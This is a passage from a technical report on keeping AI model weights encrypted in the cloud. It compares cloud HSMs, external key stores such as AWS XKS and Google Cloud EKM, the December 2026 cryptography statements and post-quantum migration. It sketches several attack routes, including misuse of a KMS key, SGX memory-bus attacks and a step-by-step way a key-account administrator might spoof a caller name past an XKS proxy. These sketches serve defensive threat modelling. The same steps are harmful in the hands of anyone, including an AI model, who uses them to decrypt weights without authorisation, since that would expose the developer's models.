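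If a developer encrypts weights before uploading them, keeping the keys in a separate account doesn't stop attackers from depriving the developer of the files, because they can do that without reading them. The developer can recover the weights from copies under Object Lock or in an air-gapped vault, provided the copies were made before the attack.

AWS has since made this form of extortion harder. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026), S3 began disabling caller-supplied keys by default in new buckets in April 2026. The change also applies to new uploads to existing buckets, but only in accounts that have no files encrypted this way. As AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ* explains, a customer who needs the feature can switch it back on, and so can an intruder with the right permissions.

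Older accounts that store model weights need a separate check. When AWS made the change, it did not alter the settings of any existing buckets in accounts that contained even one file encrypted with a caller-supplied key.

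## Dedicated hardware security modules in the cloud

An attacker can copy a key, as the LastPass thief did, or misuse it without copying it, as the Capital One intruder did through a role for which S3 would decrypt data. A hardware security module (HSM) prevents copying, but not misuse by someone with valid credentials.

An attacker who misuses a wrapping key without copying it does as much damage to existing weights as one who steals it, since 4,000 unwrap requests produce the same data keys. A stolen key also works offline, leaves nothing in the log and opens every new checkpoint until the developer changes the key. An attacker who can only use the key in place needs continued access, which an administrator can end by withdrawing a permission.

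An ordinary cloud KMS can already keep keys in shared HSMs, so a dedicated HSM is only worth its cost if it protects against someone the shared ones don't, such as another customer, the provider's staff or an administrator of the developer's own cloud account.

### What FIPS 140-3 Level 3 tests

All three providers advertise HSMs validated at Level 3 of FIPS 140, and the current version of that standard is FIPS 140-3. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and the US standards agency NIST issues the certificate jointly with its Canadian counterpart. At Level 3 the laboratory checks, among other things, that:

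- the module erases its secrets if someone opens its casing
- it identifies each operator individually
- secret keys cross its boundary only in encrypted form or through a protected channel
- abnormal temperatures and voltages don't make it leak secrets.

The certificate covers the module and not the cloud service around it. No laboratory checks whether the key policy names the right role.

### Shared, single-tenant and customer-run HSMs

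Google Cloud and Azure offer both HSM-protected keys and cheaper software-protected keys in their KMS products, and a developer has to choose the HSM option. The product names are confusing because Google's "Cloud HSM" is normally shared, while the AWS and Azure products with nearly the same name are not.

| Who shares and runs the HSM | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many customers share it; the provider runs it | AWS KMS | Cloud HSM | Key Vault Premium |
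| One customer has its own partitions; the provider runs them | – | Single-tenant Cloud HSM | Managed HSM |
| One customer administers it | CloudHSM | Bare Metal Rack HSM | Cloud HSM |

A partition is an isolated section of an HSM with its own credentials and storage. Azure's HSM cards can hold dozens of partitions, so a customer of a "single-tenant" service may still share hardware with other companies. A partition might therefore not satisfy a literal reading of RAND's third security level.

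#### AWS

AWS KMS normally shares one large fleet of HSMs among all its customers. It creates each wrapping key inside an HSM, encrypts it with keys that the service manages, and stores several encrypted copies. A customer can instead set up a CloudHSM key store. KMS then checks permissions as usual but forwards the cryptographic work to a cluster of HSMs that the customer owns and manages in AWS's data centers.

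AWS's *Key stores* states that custom key stores are not more secure than the standard one and recommends them only where regulations require a single-tenant HSM or one outside AWS. AWS makes more money from an HSM cluster than from an ordinary key, so its advice against buying a cluster is fairly credible.

A CloudHSM key store adds a way to misuse keys. KMS logs in to the cluster as a user called "kmsuser". A cluster administrator can disconnect the key store, reset that user's password and log in as kmsuser. The key policy doesn't apply to what they do next, and the KMS log doesn't record it. They may have trouble unwrapping data keys, because AWS doesn't publish the format KMS uses for them, but a developer shouldn't rely on that. The cluster's administrators therefore need the same scrutiny as the key account's.

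Dedicated HSMs are also slower. AWS guarantees 99.999% availability for standard keys but makes no such guarantee for a CloudHSM key store, and it says customers must not use one for high-volume S3 operations. With client-side encryption, the developer could use one data key for all 4,000 files, and a hundred machines would then make 100 requests instead of 400,000.

#### Google Cloud

Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management* lists a price of $1 per month for an AES-256 key in Google's shared Cloud HSM. In the single-tenant version, a customer has its own partitions, and a quorum of the customer's administrators must approve sensitive changes to them. With Bare Metal Rack HSM, the customer brings its own HSMs and Google provides the racks, power and network. This meets even a literal reading of RAND, but the developer has to build the connection between the HSMs and its software.

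#### Azure

Azure Cloud HSM likewise gives the customer full administrative control, but Azure Storage can't use its keys, so it suits only client-side encryption. Managed HSM works with Azure's own services and has separate access rules, which make it the most relevant of these products to the question of who can decrypt.

### How Azure Managed HSM handles a request

Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM* describes the design of Managed HSM in unusual detail. Each customer gets a pool of three instances on servers in different racks. Each server has a Marvell LiquidSecurity HSM card, on which the customer has a partition. The partition connects to the outside world through a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose memory the machine's operator should not be able to read. Managed HSM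 uses Intel's version, SGX, in which each protected area is called an enclave.

Suppose that an inference server wants to unwrap a data key that the developer's software stored with the weights:

1. The server gets an access token from Entra ID and connects to the pool. The encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, so the host machine can't read the request.
2. The program in the enclave verifies the token and checks its own list of permissions to see whether this server may use this key.
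3. The program passes the wrapped data key to the HSM partition. It logs in with credentials that it generated at random when it set up the partition.
4. The HSM unwraps the data key, and the program returns it to the server.

Neither the customer nor Microsoft's staff has the credentials in step 3, so nobody can log in to the HSM directly the way a CloudHSM administrator can. Microsoft owns the HSM cards, but this only lets it create, resize and delete partitions and make backups it can't read.

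Customers still have to trust Microsoft's software. When a server fails, a new instance uses attestation to prove that it runs code signed with the Managed HSM team's key, and a healthy instance then shares its secrets with the new one. A malicious version signed with the same key could presumably obtain those secrets too. Microsoft says that no other Azure team can use the key to sign code, but this safeguard depends on people and procedures, whereas the rest of the design relies on hardware.

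### The security domain and its quorum

If Azure loses all three instances at once, only the customer can restore the keys, using a file called the security domain. This file contains the partition's credentials, the keys that protect its data and an initial backup. The customer must download it before the HSM becomes usable.

Microsoft's *Control your data in the cloud by using Managed HSM* explains that the customer creates at least three RSA key pairs and sends Microsoft the public keys. The service then encrypts the security domain with a symmetric key, splits that key into shares, and encrypts one share with each public key. The customer decides how many shares are needed to recover the symmetric key.

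The splitting method is Shamir's Secret Sharing. For a quorum of two out of three, the service encodes the secret *s* in a straight line, *f(x) = s + ax*, where *a* is random and all arithmetic is modulo a prime number. The three shares are *f*(1), *f*(2) and *f*(3). With a prime of 101, a secret of 42 and *a* = 17, the shares are 59, 76 and 93. Any two points determine the line, so the holders of the first two shares can recover the secret by computing 2 × 59 − 76 = 42. One share alone reveals nothing about the secret, because every possible secret has a line through that point. For a quorum of *k*, the service uses a polynomial of degree *k* − 1 instead of a line.

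The quorum helps prevent someone from copying the developer's keys. Anyone with enough of the RSA private keys, the security domain file and a recent backup could load the developer's keys into a new HSM in their own subscription and make themselves its administrator. Microsoft's *Secure your Azure Managed HSM deployment* recommends keeping the private keys on encrypted offline drives in safes at different locations, and suggests an alert for downloads of the security domain. Backups are easier to overlook, since they normally go to an Azure storage account, where an intruder may already have access.

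None of this affects everyday decryption. The inference server in the example needs no quorum, and neither does an attacker who controls it.

### Can a subscription administrator use the keys?

In an ordinary key vault that uses Azure's general roles, the owner of the subscription can give themselves permission to use any key. In Managed HSM, Azure's general roles cover the HSM as a resource, including creating and deleting it, while a separate set of roles, stored and enforced inside the HSM service, covers the keys. According to Microsoft, administrators of the subscription, or of the group of subscriptions it belongs to, can't override these local roles.

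A subscription administrator therefore can't grant themselves use of a key, but may get it in other ways:

- **Through a permitted machine.** If the inference servers are in the same subscription, the administrator can take one over, or attach its managed identity to a machine of their own.
- **Through a group.** Microsoft advises giving the HSM Administrator role to a group instead of individuals, so that deleting one user doesn't lock everyone out. Whoever controls the group's membership can then add themselves.
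- **Through the tenant.** Microsoft says that Global Administrators of the customer's Entra tenant can also set access rules within the pool. A subscription administrator doesn't normally have that role, but an attacker who obtains it can use the keys.

Keeping the HSM and the machines that use it in different subscriptions fixes the first of these problems. A separate tenant for the HSM addresses the risk from the main tenant's Global Administrators.

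Managed HSM is therefore a dedicated HSM that does help against misuse, but because of its access rules, not its hardware. It helps only with client-side encryption, because Azure Storage doesn't check whether the reader may use the key.

### Key attestation

Managed HSM can produce signed evidence that a key was generated and processed inside validated hardware, and Google's Cloud HSM issues a similar statement when it creates a key. This helps a developer show an auditor, or its own security team, that nobody made the wrapping key on a laptop and kept a copy. The evidence only addresses copying, so a key with a valid attestation can still have a policy that lets every engineer decrypt with it.

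### Physical attacks on SGX

Microsoft claims that its staff can't reach customers' keys even with physical access to the servers. Research from 2025 gives reason to doubt that SGX can support such a strong claim.

In *WireTap* (2025), Seto, Duran and colleagues used equipment costing less than $1,000, including a small circuit board that they placed between a server's processor and its memory. SGX on recent server processors encrypts memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. By watching for repeated ciphertext while the processor computed a signature, the researchers recovered the key that a fully updated machine uses to sign its attestations.

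*Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) used a board costing about $50 that behaves normally while the machine starts and passes its checks, then redirects memory addresses so that an attacker can read and change data inside an enclave. Like the earlier attack, it worked on DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to newer DDR5 memory and to other TEEs from Intel and AMD. Intel says SGX is not meant to withstand attacks of this kind.

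None of these researchers attacked Managed HSM, so any conclusion about it is an inference. Whether the attacks would work on it depends largely on its processors, which Microsoft doesn't name. Intel's older SGX design added a fresh counter to each memory write and checked for tampering, so these attacks wouldn't work on it in the same form.

If the service uses the newer design, someone with access to the rack could perhaps read the credentials for the HSM partition from the enclave's memory. They could then use the keys without passing the permission check in step 2, although they could not copy them out of the HSM. A stolen attestation key might be worse, because it could let an impostor join the pool as a replacement instance and receive the pool's secrets. Microsoft may have further checks that prevent this, such as a list of known processors.

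An intruder in the weights account can't do any of this because they cannot physically install a circuit board in Microsoft's locked cages. The research concerns an insider at the provider or a government that could compel one.

### Where key custody uses public-key cryptography

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. Public-key cryptography uses pairs of keys, one of which is public, and its security depends on mathematical problems such as factoring large numbers. Model weights themselves get only symmetric encryption, normally AES-256. The systems that look after the keys use both:

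| Step | Type of cryptography | What an attacker could gain by breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the weights with a data key | Symmetric | The weights |
| Wrapping data keys in AWS KMS, or for Google Cloud Storage | Symmetric | The data keys |
| Wrapping the root key for Azure Storage | Public-key (RSA) | The root key |
| Connecting to the KMS | Public-key to agree on a session key, then symmetric | Data keys in transit |
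| Importing a wrapping key | Usually public-key (RSA) | The wrapping key |
| Protecting the shares of Azure's security domain | Public-key (RSA) | The recovery secrets |
| Signing attestations and Entra ID's access tokens | Public-key | A false identity |

Unlike the other providers, Azure has required RSA keys for wrapping data keys in its storage service. A developer who uses client-side encryption can instead choose an AES key in Managed HSM. The choice matters more with client-side encryption because the wrapped data keys are stored beside the weights, so a thief can copy both.

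The connection to the KMS is the most exposed step on all three clouds. With client-side encryption, each reply contains a plaintext data key, protected only by the connection's encryption. Someone who records the traffic today and breaks the key agreement years later would learn the data keys. They would still need the encrypted weights, but the same recording may include their download. With server-side encryption, the storage service sends the decrypted weights, also protected only by the connection's encryption.

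Importing a wrapping key puts the key itself at similar risk. Microsoft says that an imported key never exists in plaintext outside an HSM. That is true of the transfer, but an attacker could still target the encrypted package later. Generating the key inside the HSM avoids the need for a package.

### The December 2026 statement on cryptographic weaknesses

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of public-key methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies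 plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

The statement names no algorithms and doesn't mention symmetric encryption, such as AES, so it gives no reason to doubt or trust the encryption of stored weights. The NSA, the US agency responsible for securing classified systems, and two other agencies were just as reserved. They wrote on December 2 that the discoveries affect "some cryptography currently in use" but pose no "immediate and widespread threat".

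Outside experts have tried to work out more from a technical advisory the NSA issued the same day. It tells organizations to look for certain algorithms, including most elliptic curves smaller than 384 bits, but doesn't single out RSA. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026) is less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, because the NSA's earlier guidance already favored 384-bit curves and RSA. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the head of Cloudflare, which received a briefing, advised people to assume both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

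These readings would have different consequences for weights. If only 256-bit curves are weak, the danger is mainly to connections, which commonly use such curves to agree on a session key. If RSA is weak too, the danger extends to imported keys, the security domain and wrapping for Azure Storage. Connections come first under either reading, so a developer can upgrade them before knowing which is right.

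### Post-quantum support

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all signed Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which backs a faster move to NIST's standards. The two most relevant here are ML-KEM, which lets two machines agree on a session key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures.

AWS has documented the most post-quantum progress with connections. AWS's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists KMS, IAM and S3 among the services that combine an elliptic-curve method with ML-KEM. AWS explains that the two ends of a connection generate one key with each method and merge them, so an eavesdropper would have to break both methods. KMS added this protection in April 2025, at first only on endpoints not restricted to FIPS-validated cryptography, as Weibel reported in *ML-KEM post-quantum TLS now supported in Amazon KMS, ACM, and Secrets Manager*.

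AWS's servers support ML-KEM but still accept older methods for compatibility, so an inference server with outdated software can connect without ML-KEM and show no error. For S3, AWS says that customers must update their clients and that it will add logs showing the key agreement method later. The developer therefore has to check the software on every machine that loads weights.

ML-DSA keys in AWS KMS do not solve this problem, because they are for signing things, such as a file of weights. AWS notes that protecting requests to KMS also takes a post-quantum connection. For secrets stored in a related service, AWS says that customers only need to upgrade the client to prevent recorded traffic from being decrypted later, because the stored copies are already encrypted under KMS keys. The same reasoning should apply to weights whose data keys AWS KMS wraps with AES. However, AWS was writing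 about quantum computers, not the December findings.

Google Cloud KMS introduced post-quantum signatures for software-protected keys in preview in February 2025, and added ML-KEM keys later that year. Microsoft has more quantum-vulnerable cryptography to replace in Managed HSM. According to its guides, the security domain uses RSA keys, and instances connect to each other over TLS 1.2, an older protocol that doesn't support the standard ML-KEM methods. Those connections stay inside Microsoft's data centers, so the security domain is the more pressing concern for customers. Until Microsoft offers an alternative to RSA, a developer should keep the encrypted security domain file as secret as the private keys that decrypt it.

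*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's transition plan. Six weeks after its release, NIST (2026) called for organizations to "aggressively accelerate" the change, starting with high-risk systems. According to Soghoian, the agency will soon publish an earlier date for retiring the old methods.

Upgrading to a post-quantum connection doesn't protect traffic that someone has already recorded. A developer that suspects its traffic was recorded can re-encrypt its stored weights under new data keys and send those keys only over post-quantum connections. Re-encryption doesn't protect copies of the weights that a thief already has.

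## Key managers outside the cloud

An external key store keeps the wrapping key in a key manager outside the cloud, which the developer runs itself or pays another company to run. The cloud's KMS sends each request to wrap or unwrap a data key to that manager. A dedicated HSM in a provider's data center, by contrast, keeps the wrapping key inside the cloud. AWS and Google Cloud both offer external key stores, and Azure has a preview version.

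On all three clouds, an external key store makes it harder for the provider to decrypt stored weights without the developer finding out. On AWS, it can also stop an administrator of the key account. It does not stop an attacker who controls an inference server.

### Importing a key or keeping it outside

Providers also let customers import a key generated elsewhere, a practice called "bring your own key". AWS says that customers who import a key can choose how to generate it, keep a backup outside AWS, set an expiry date and delete the key from AWS at any time. Until the key expires or the customer deletes it, AWS KMS keeps a copy and uses it in its own HSMs like any other key. Importing a key therefore doesn't change who can decrypt the weights.

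An external key never enters the cloud. AWS's *External key stores* calls this "hold your own keys". The developer can withdraw an external key just by no longer answering AWS's requests, without having to ask AWS to delete a copy, as with an imported key. *Azure Managed HSM External Key Management*, by the Swiss HSM maker Securosys, draws the same distinction for Azure.

An "external" key manager only has to be outside the provider's cloud. AWS allows it to run in the customer's own building, in a rented data center or in another cloud, and it can be software without a hardware security module (HSM).

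### One decryption through AWS XKS

AWS calls its version XKS, short for "external key store". The developer has to supply an external key manager, which holds a 256-bit AES key, and an XKS proxy, a program that passes requests between AWS KMS and the key manager. KMS communicates only with the proxy, either over the internet or through a private connection in AWS's network.

Suppose that an inference server in the workload account needs to unwrap a data key, and that the wrapping key in the key account belongs to an external key store:

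1. The server, using the role Inference, sends the wrapped data key to AWS KMS, as it would with any other key.
2. KMS checks the key policy and the role's IAM policy. If either doesn't allow the request, it fails and the proxy never receives it.
3. KMS sends the wrapped data key to the proxy, along with the name of the external key and details of who is asking. It signs this request with a secret that it shares with the proxy.
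4. The proxy verifies the signature. It may also check rules of its own before it passes the wrapped data key to the key manager.
5. The key manager removes one layer of encryption with the external key, and the proxy returns the result to KMS. The data key still has another layer around it.
6. KMS removes the remaining layer with a key in its own HSMs and returns the data key to the server.

The server's software doesn't have to change, because it only calls KMS. S3 can use an external key in the same way when it does the decrypting.

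### Double encryption

AWS wraps each data key twice. KMS first encrypts the data key *D* with its own key *A*, then asks the key manager to encrypt the result with the external key *X*. The developer stores the outcome, *W*, next to the weights:

*W = E*<sub>X</sub>(*E*<sub>A</sub>(*D*))

Neither AWS nor the developer can unwrap the data key alone. AWS has *A* but needs *X* to remove the outer layer of encryption. The developer can remove that layer with *X*, but this only gives it *E*<sub>A</sub>(*D*), the data key still encrypted under *A*.

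This protects the developer from weaknesses in its own equipment. An intruder who takes over the proxy or copies the external key can't read any data keys. Someone who records the traffic between KMS and the proxy, and later breaks the connection's public-key cryptography, gets only data keys encrypted with AES. The reply in step 6 is as exposed as it would be with an ordinary key.

AWS allows KMS keys in different accounts to use the same external key, so an attacker might create a KMS key in their own account that uses the developer's external key. The inner layer of encryption would still protect the developer's data keys, because KMS generates a different inner key for every KMS key. AWS says the attacker's KMS key therefore can't decrypt anything wrapped under the developer's KMS key.

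The developer can't decrypt its data keys outside AWS, even though it holds the external key. To move to another cloud, it has to decrypt them through KMS first.

### A second policy at the proxy

The optional rules in step 4 are what make an external key store useful against an attacker who can edit the key policy. According to AWS's *Control access to your external key store*, these rules are independent of key policies, IAM policies and grants, all of which continue to apply. The proxy bases its decision on details that KMS includes in each request:

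| Detail | What the proxy learns | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | The full name of the user or role | If an AWS service is the caller, only the service's name or "AWS Internal" |
| Key | The full name of the KMS key, including its account | None |
| Operation | What the caller asked KMS to do, such as decrypt or re-encrypt | AWS may add new operations |
| Service | The AWS service that called KMS for the user or role | Missing if they called KMS directly |
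| Network | The private network and VPC endpoint the request came through | Missing if the caller doesn't own the key |
| Request ID | A number that also appears in AWS's own log | None |

The limitation on network details affects the three-account arrangement. Because the inference servers are in the workload account and the key is in the key account, the proxy apparently doesn't receive details of which endpoint a request came through. The developer therefore has to restrict endpoints in the key policy, where an administrator of the key account can remove the restriction.

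AWS publishes a sample proxy with a file of example rules. This version of its decryption rule accepts only the Inference role:

```
allow(uri_path_prefix: String, "decrypt", metadata: EncryptMetadata)
    if uri_path_prefix = "/weights-keys"
    and metadata.awsPrincipalArn =
        "arn:aws:iam::444455556666:role/Inference"
    and metadata.kmsOperation = "Decrypt"
    and metadata.kmsViaService = nil;
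```

The path identifies the key store for weights, since one proxy can serve several key stores. The next condition names the role. Limiting the operation to "Decrypt" rules out re-encryption, which an attacker could use to move a data key to a different wrapping key. The last condition requires the role to call KMS directly, as it does with client-side encryption. If the file contains no other rule for decryption, the proxy refuses all other decryption requests. Training jobs need a separate rule that lets them encrypt, because KMS calls the proxy to encrypt each new data key.

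AWS wrote the sample file for testing and turned off the line that names the caller, so a proxy that uses the file unchanged accepts any caller that KMS accepts. AWS's example of a caller's name shows a user, not a role, so a developer who adapts the sample should check the proxy's log to see how AWS writes role names before relying on an exact match.

An intruder with administrative control of the key account could rewrite the key policy to let their own role decrypt. KMS would then accept the intruder's decryption request and forward it to the proxy with the role's name, but the proxy would refuse it. Creating a grant wouldn't help the intruder either.

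The proxy's rules can stop an intruder only if the intruder can't edit them. AWS lets customers run the proxy inside their own AWS network, but if it runs in the key account, an administrator there can probably change its rules as easily as the key policy. The proxy should be in another account, preferably outside the developer's main AWS organization, or outside AWS altogether.

The proxy also has to trust AWS about who is calling. The signature shows that the request came from a holder of the shared secret, normally KMS, but the proxy can't check whether the Inference role made the original call. AWS says it may add more details to requests, including evidence of what code the caller is running, but those would also come from AWS.

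The developer can use logs as a partial check on decryption requests. AWS recommends that the proxy record each request ID so that customers can compare its log with AWS's. If a decryption appears in the proxy's log but not in AWS's, someone may have used the shared secret to contact the proxy directly, or AWS may have made a request that it didn't log.

### AWS's withdrawal of mutual TLS

AWS used to offer mutual TLS as another way for the proxy to recognize KMS. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections, normally only the server proves its identity, by presenting a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client presents one too, so a proxy could reject any client without AWS's certificate. AWS said this protected customers even if the shared secret leaked.

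AWS withdrew support for mutual TLS in 2026 because of a rule for Google's Chrome browser. After June 15, 2026, the certificate authorities that Chrome trusts may no longer issue certificates for clients, and AWS got its certificate from one of them. Customers haven't been able to create an external key store with a proxy that requires mutual TLS since March 16, and KMS hasn't been able to connect to any such proxy since June 15. Customers now have to rely on the signature, and therefore on the shared secret.

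Double encryption limits the damage if the secret leaks. Someone with the secret who can reach the proxy can remove the outer layer of encryption from a wrapped data key, but the inner layer remains.

An administrator of the key account who knows the secret is more dangerous, and might be able to get around the proxy's rules:

1. The administrator changes the key policy so that their own role can decrypt.
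2. They change the key store's settings so that KMS sends its requests to a proxy of their own.
3. Their proxy replaces the name of their role with Inference, signs the altered request with the shared secret and forwards it to the developer's proxy.
4. The developer's proxy removes the outer layer. The administrator's proxy passes the result to KMS, which removes the inner layer and returns the data key to the administrator.

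This is an inference from AWS's published design, and AWS may have safeguards it doesn't describe. Mutual TLS would have prevented step 3, because the administrator's proxy wouldn't have had AWS's certificate.

It is also difficult to keep the secret from administrators of the key account, since someone there has to enter it in AWS. AWS's web console accepts it in an unencrypted file, which could remain on a laptop for years. An intruder who arrives after the secret is entered will find it harder to obtain, because AWS encrypts its stored copy. A developer can reduce the risk by replacing the secret regularly, and by having KMS reach the proxy through a private connection in an account that the key administrators don't control.

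### Google Cloud External Key Manager

Google Cloud's equivalent is Cloud External Key Manager (Cloud EKM). Google Cloud also encrypts data keys twice, once with a key in Cloud KMS and once with a key in the external key manager. Before Cloud KMS can use the external key, the developer must give the Google Cloud project access to it in the key manager.

An external key doesn't change whose permission Google checks when Cloud Storage decrypts the weights. To add a check on the reader, the developer still has to encrypt them on the client side, which also works with external keys.

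Cloud KMS can reach the key manager over the internet or through a private network. With an internet connection, the developer has to manually create and replace each key in the key manager and then make the matching change in Cloud KMS. With a private network, the developer can instead use coordinated keys, which Cloud KMS can create, replace or destroy by sending requests to the key manager. Cloud KMS can also replace these keys on a schedule.

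Coordinated keys save work for a company with hundreds of keys, but they give administrators of the key project some power over the outside key manager. Google says it can't change permissions in that key manager, and that the customer can withdraw Google's access. For the few keys that protect model weights, managing them manually adds little work, and it prevents an intruder in the key project from asking the key manager to destroy the external key.

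Google also offers a version in which a partner company runs the key manager for customers with sovereignty requirements, such as a rule that a local company must control the keys. A developer can also use Cloud EKM with its own HSMs in Google's Bare Metal Rack HSM service, although the HSMs would still be in a building that Google controls.

### Whether a reason code can expose a thief

Google has a feature for external keys called Key Access Justifications, which neither AWS's request details nor the documentation for Azure's preview appears to match. When Cloud KMS asks the key manager to use a key, it includes a code with the reason for the request. The developer can set the key manager to refuse certain reasons. These are the most relevant codes in Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes*:

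| Reason code | When Google sends it |
|---|---|
| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS | Someone uses the customer's account for any access that its IAM policy authorizes |
| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT | The customer has asked Google for help |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE | Google's staff are investigating or repairing a technical problem |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW | Google is checking for security problems, fraud or abuse |
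| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION | Google's systems are doing automatic work, such as backups |
| THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST | Google is responding to a legal request |
| CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING | A technical fault prevents Google from giving a more precise reason |

The developer can't use reason codes to tell a thief from a legitimate user. Google sends the first code for any access that the customer's permissions allow, including access by someone with stolen credentials. The developer can't refuse requests with that code without also blocking its own inference servers, which produce it every time they load the weights.

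Google's reason code MODIFIED_CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS might have exposed an attacker who tricked Google's support staff into resetting the organization's most powerful account. Google sent the code if a Google administrator had reset that account in the previous seven days, or if Google had accessed something in the same project or folder in an emergency. The list of reason codes still includes it, but Google no longer generates it, according to Google Cloud's *Class AccessReason (3.13.0)*.

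The codes are much more useful for controlling Google's own access. A developer could accept requests from its own programs and refuse those that result from legal requests, staff investigations or reviews. The code CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING is harder to handle because it can stand for access by Google's support staff as well as by the customer. Google Cloud recommends accepting it to avoid outages, but a developer that is mainly worried about Google's staff should refuse it, even though some attempts to load the weights will then fail.

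In *Key Access Justifications*, Valente (2019), a product manager at Google, made the strong claim that combining external keys with reason codes leaves Google no way to decrypt stored data without the customer's approval. Valente based this partly on Google's commitment to protect the integrity of the reasons it gives. The developer can be confident that Google needs the developer's key manager to unwrap a stored data key, but can't independently verify Google's reason for asking.

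### Azure's preview

Azure's external key management became available in preview in July 2026 as an addition to Managed HSM. Securosys (2026) announced its own proxy for it on July 8. The preview covers all of Azure's public regions, but Microsoft has to enable it for each customer. The feature is meant to protect stored data in Azure services that support customer-managed keys.

When Azure Storage needs to unwrap its root key, it calls Managed HSM, which forwards the request to the customer's proxy. The proxy passes it to the external HSM and returns the result. As with Google's version, an external key does not add a check on who reads the data.

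Azure requires mutual TLS, which AWS has dropped. *EKM (External Key Management)*, by Eviden, an IT company that makes a key manager, explains that Microsoft issues Managed HSM's certificate and replaces it automatically. The customer downloads the root certificates from Azure and configures the proxy to accept only clients whose certificates derive from them. Chrome's rule restricts only the certificate authorities on its own list, so a provider that uses a private authority can presumably keep offering mutual TLS, and AWS could probably do the same.

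Azure's preview seems weaker than XKS in two other ways. Eviden and Securosys describe a single layer of encryption, which the outside HSM removes. If that is the whole design, the proxy handles the unwrapped key, and an intruder who takes over the proxy could read it, so the security of the outside equipment matters more than on AWS. Eviden's software also has a testing setting that turns off the check on Azure's certificate. If someone left the check off by mistake, anyone who could reach the proxy might be able to unwrap keys.

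The outside key manager also receives less information about the caller. The proxy can identify the Managed HSM, but apparently not the program that sent the request to it. The customer gives the Managed HSM permission to use the external key, and roles in Managed HSM determine which programs may use it. Eviden's only example of the details Azure sends, from a connection test, contains two ID numbers and the name of the HSM pool. Unless actual unwrapping requests contain more, a developer can't write a rule that accepts only one inference role. An attacker who controls the roles in Managed HSM could then give their own program permission to use the key, and the outside key manager would treat its requests like any others.

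### Which attackers an external key stops

The table compares three arrangements on AWS. It assumes client-side encryption, and that the attacker already has the encrypted files.

| Can this attacker decrypt the weights? | Ordinary KMS key | External key, no rules at the proxy | External key, proxy accepts only the Inference role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with the Inference role's credentials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
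| Administrator of the key account | Yes, by changing the key policy | Yes, by changing the key policy | No, unless they can get around the proxy's rules |
| Insider at the provider | Depends on the provider's own controls | Only through the proxy, or while the model is in use | Only with a false caller name, or while the model is in use |
| Government with a legal order to the provider | Depends on what the provider can and must do | Only through the proxy, or while the model is in use | Only with a false caller name, or while the model is in use |

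#### A stolen role

An external key doesn't stop a thief who has the Inference role's credentials, because the proxy accepts requests from that role. The proxy could limit requests from each role, but the thief needs only 4,000 unwrap requests, the same number as a server that loads the model once. The developer does get a log that the thief can't reach, and can shut off the key from outside AWS.

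#### An administrator of the key account

The proxy's rule is the main benefit against attackers other than the provider, because decrypting weights under a new role then requires changes in two places, by people who work with different systems. But a developer can get much of this benefit within AWS by using a resource control policy that limits decryption to the workload account.

An administrator of the whole organization can remove a resource control policy but cannot remove a rule at an outside proxy. The proxy rule still gives only limited protection against this administrator, who can usually enter the workload account and use the Inference role, which the proxy accepts.

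#### An insider at the provider

With an ordinary key, AWS has everything it needs to decrypt stored weights, and the developer relies on AWS's internal controls to prevent that. With an external key, even an insider who defeated all those controls would need to go through the proxy to unwrap a stored data key, and the request would appear in the developer's log. If the proxy restricted which callers could use the key, the insider would also have to make KMS send a false caller identity.

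However, the insider could wait until someone loads the model. KMS handles each unwrapped data key before returning it, and the inference servers have the weights in memory. An external key therefore helps most with weights that nobody is using, such as old checkpoints and retired models. If the developer keeps the external key for these weights disconnected, AWS can't unwrap their data keys. A frontier model that runs all day on the provider's machines gets much less protection.

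#### A legal order to the provider

A government might order a cloud provider to hand over a developer's data, possibly without telling the developer. If an external key protects the data, the provider can hand over the stored ciphertext but can't unwrap the data keys without contacting the developer's key manager. The developer would then have a chance to notice the request, refuse it and challenge the order. Google marks key requests made for legal demands with a code, so the key manager can refuse them automatically. AWS doesn't include a reason in its request details, so a developer using AWS has to rely on a rule about which callers to allow.

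An order might also require the provider to copy weights from a running machine's memory. Whether a court can demand that depends on the country's law, but the external key wouldn't prevent the copying.

The developer's location also matters, because a court with authority over the developer can order it to hand over the weights or the key. For an American developer on an American cloud, an external key mostly determines who receives the order. The key could protect the weights more if the developer and its key manager were in a different country from the provider's headquarters, although the model would still run on the provider's machines.

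### The providers' view and the advocates' case

The providers discourage most customers from using external keys. AWS describes all its key store options as "equally secure" and says external key stores (XKS) are "not recommended" unless a customer has an unchangeable requirement to keep keys outside AWS. Even then, it prefers CloudHSM if the requirement allows it. When it launched XKS, AWS wrote that the extra work and risk of outages would outweigh the "perceived security benefits" for most customers. It added that some customers had asked for the feature without needing it for compliance, and all of them eventually chose keys inside AWS.

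Microsoft similarly says external key management is for meeting specific regulations, "not increasing baseline security". Where no such regulation applies, it considers Managed HSM the stronger choice.

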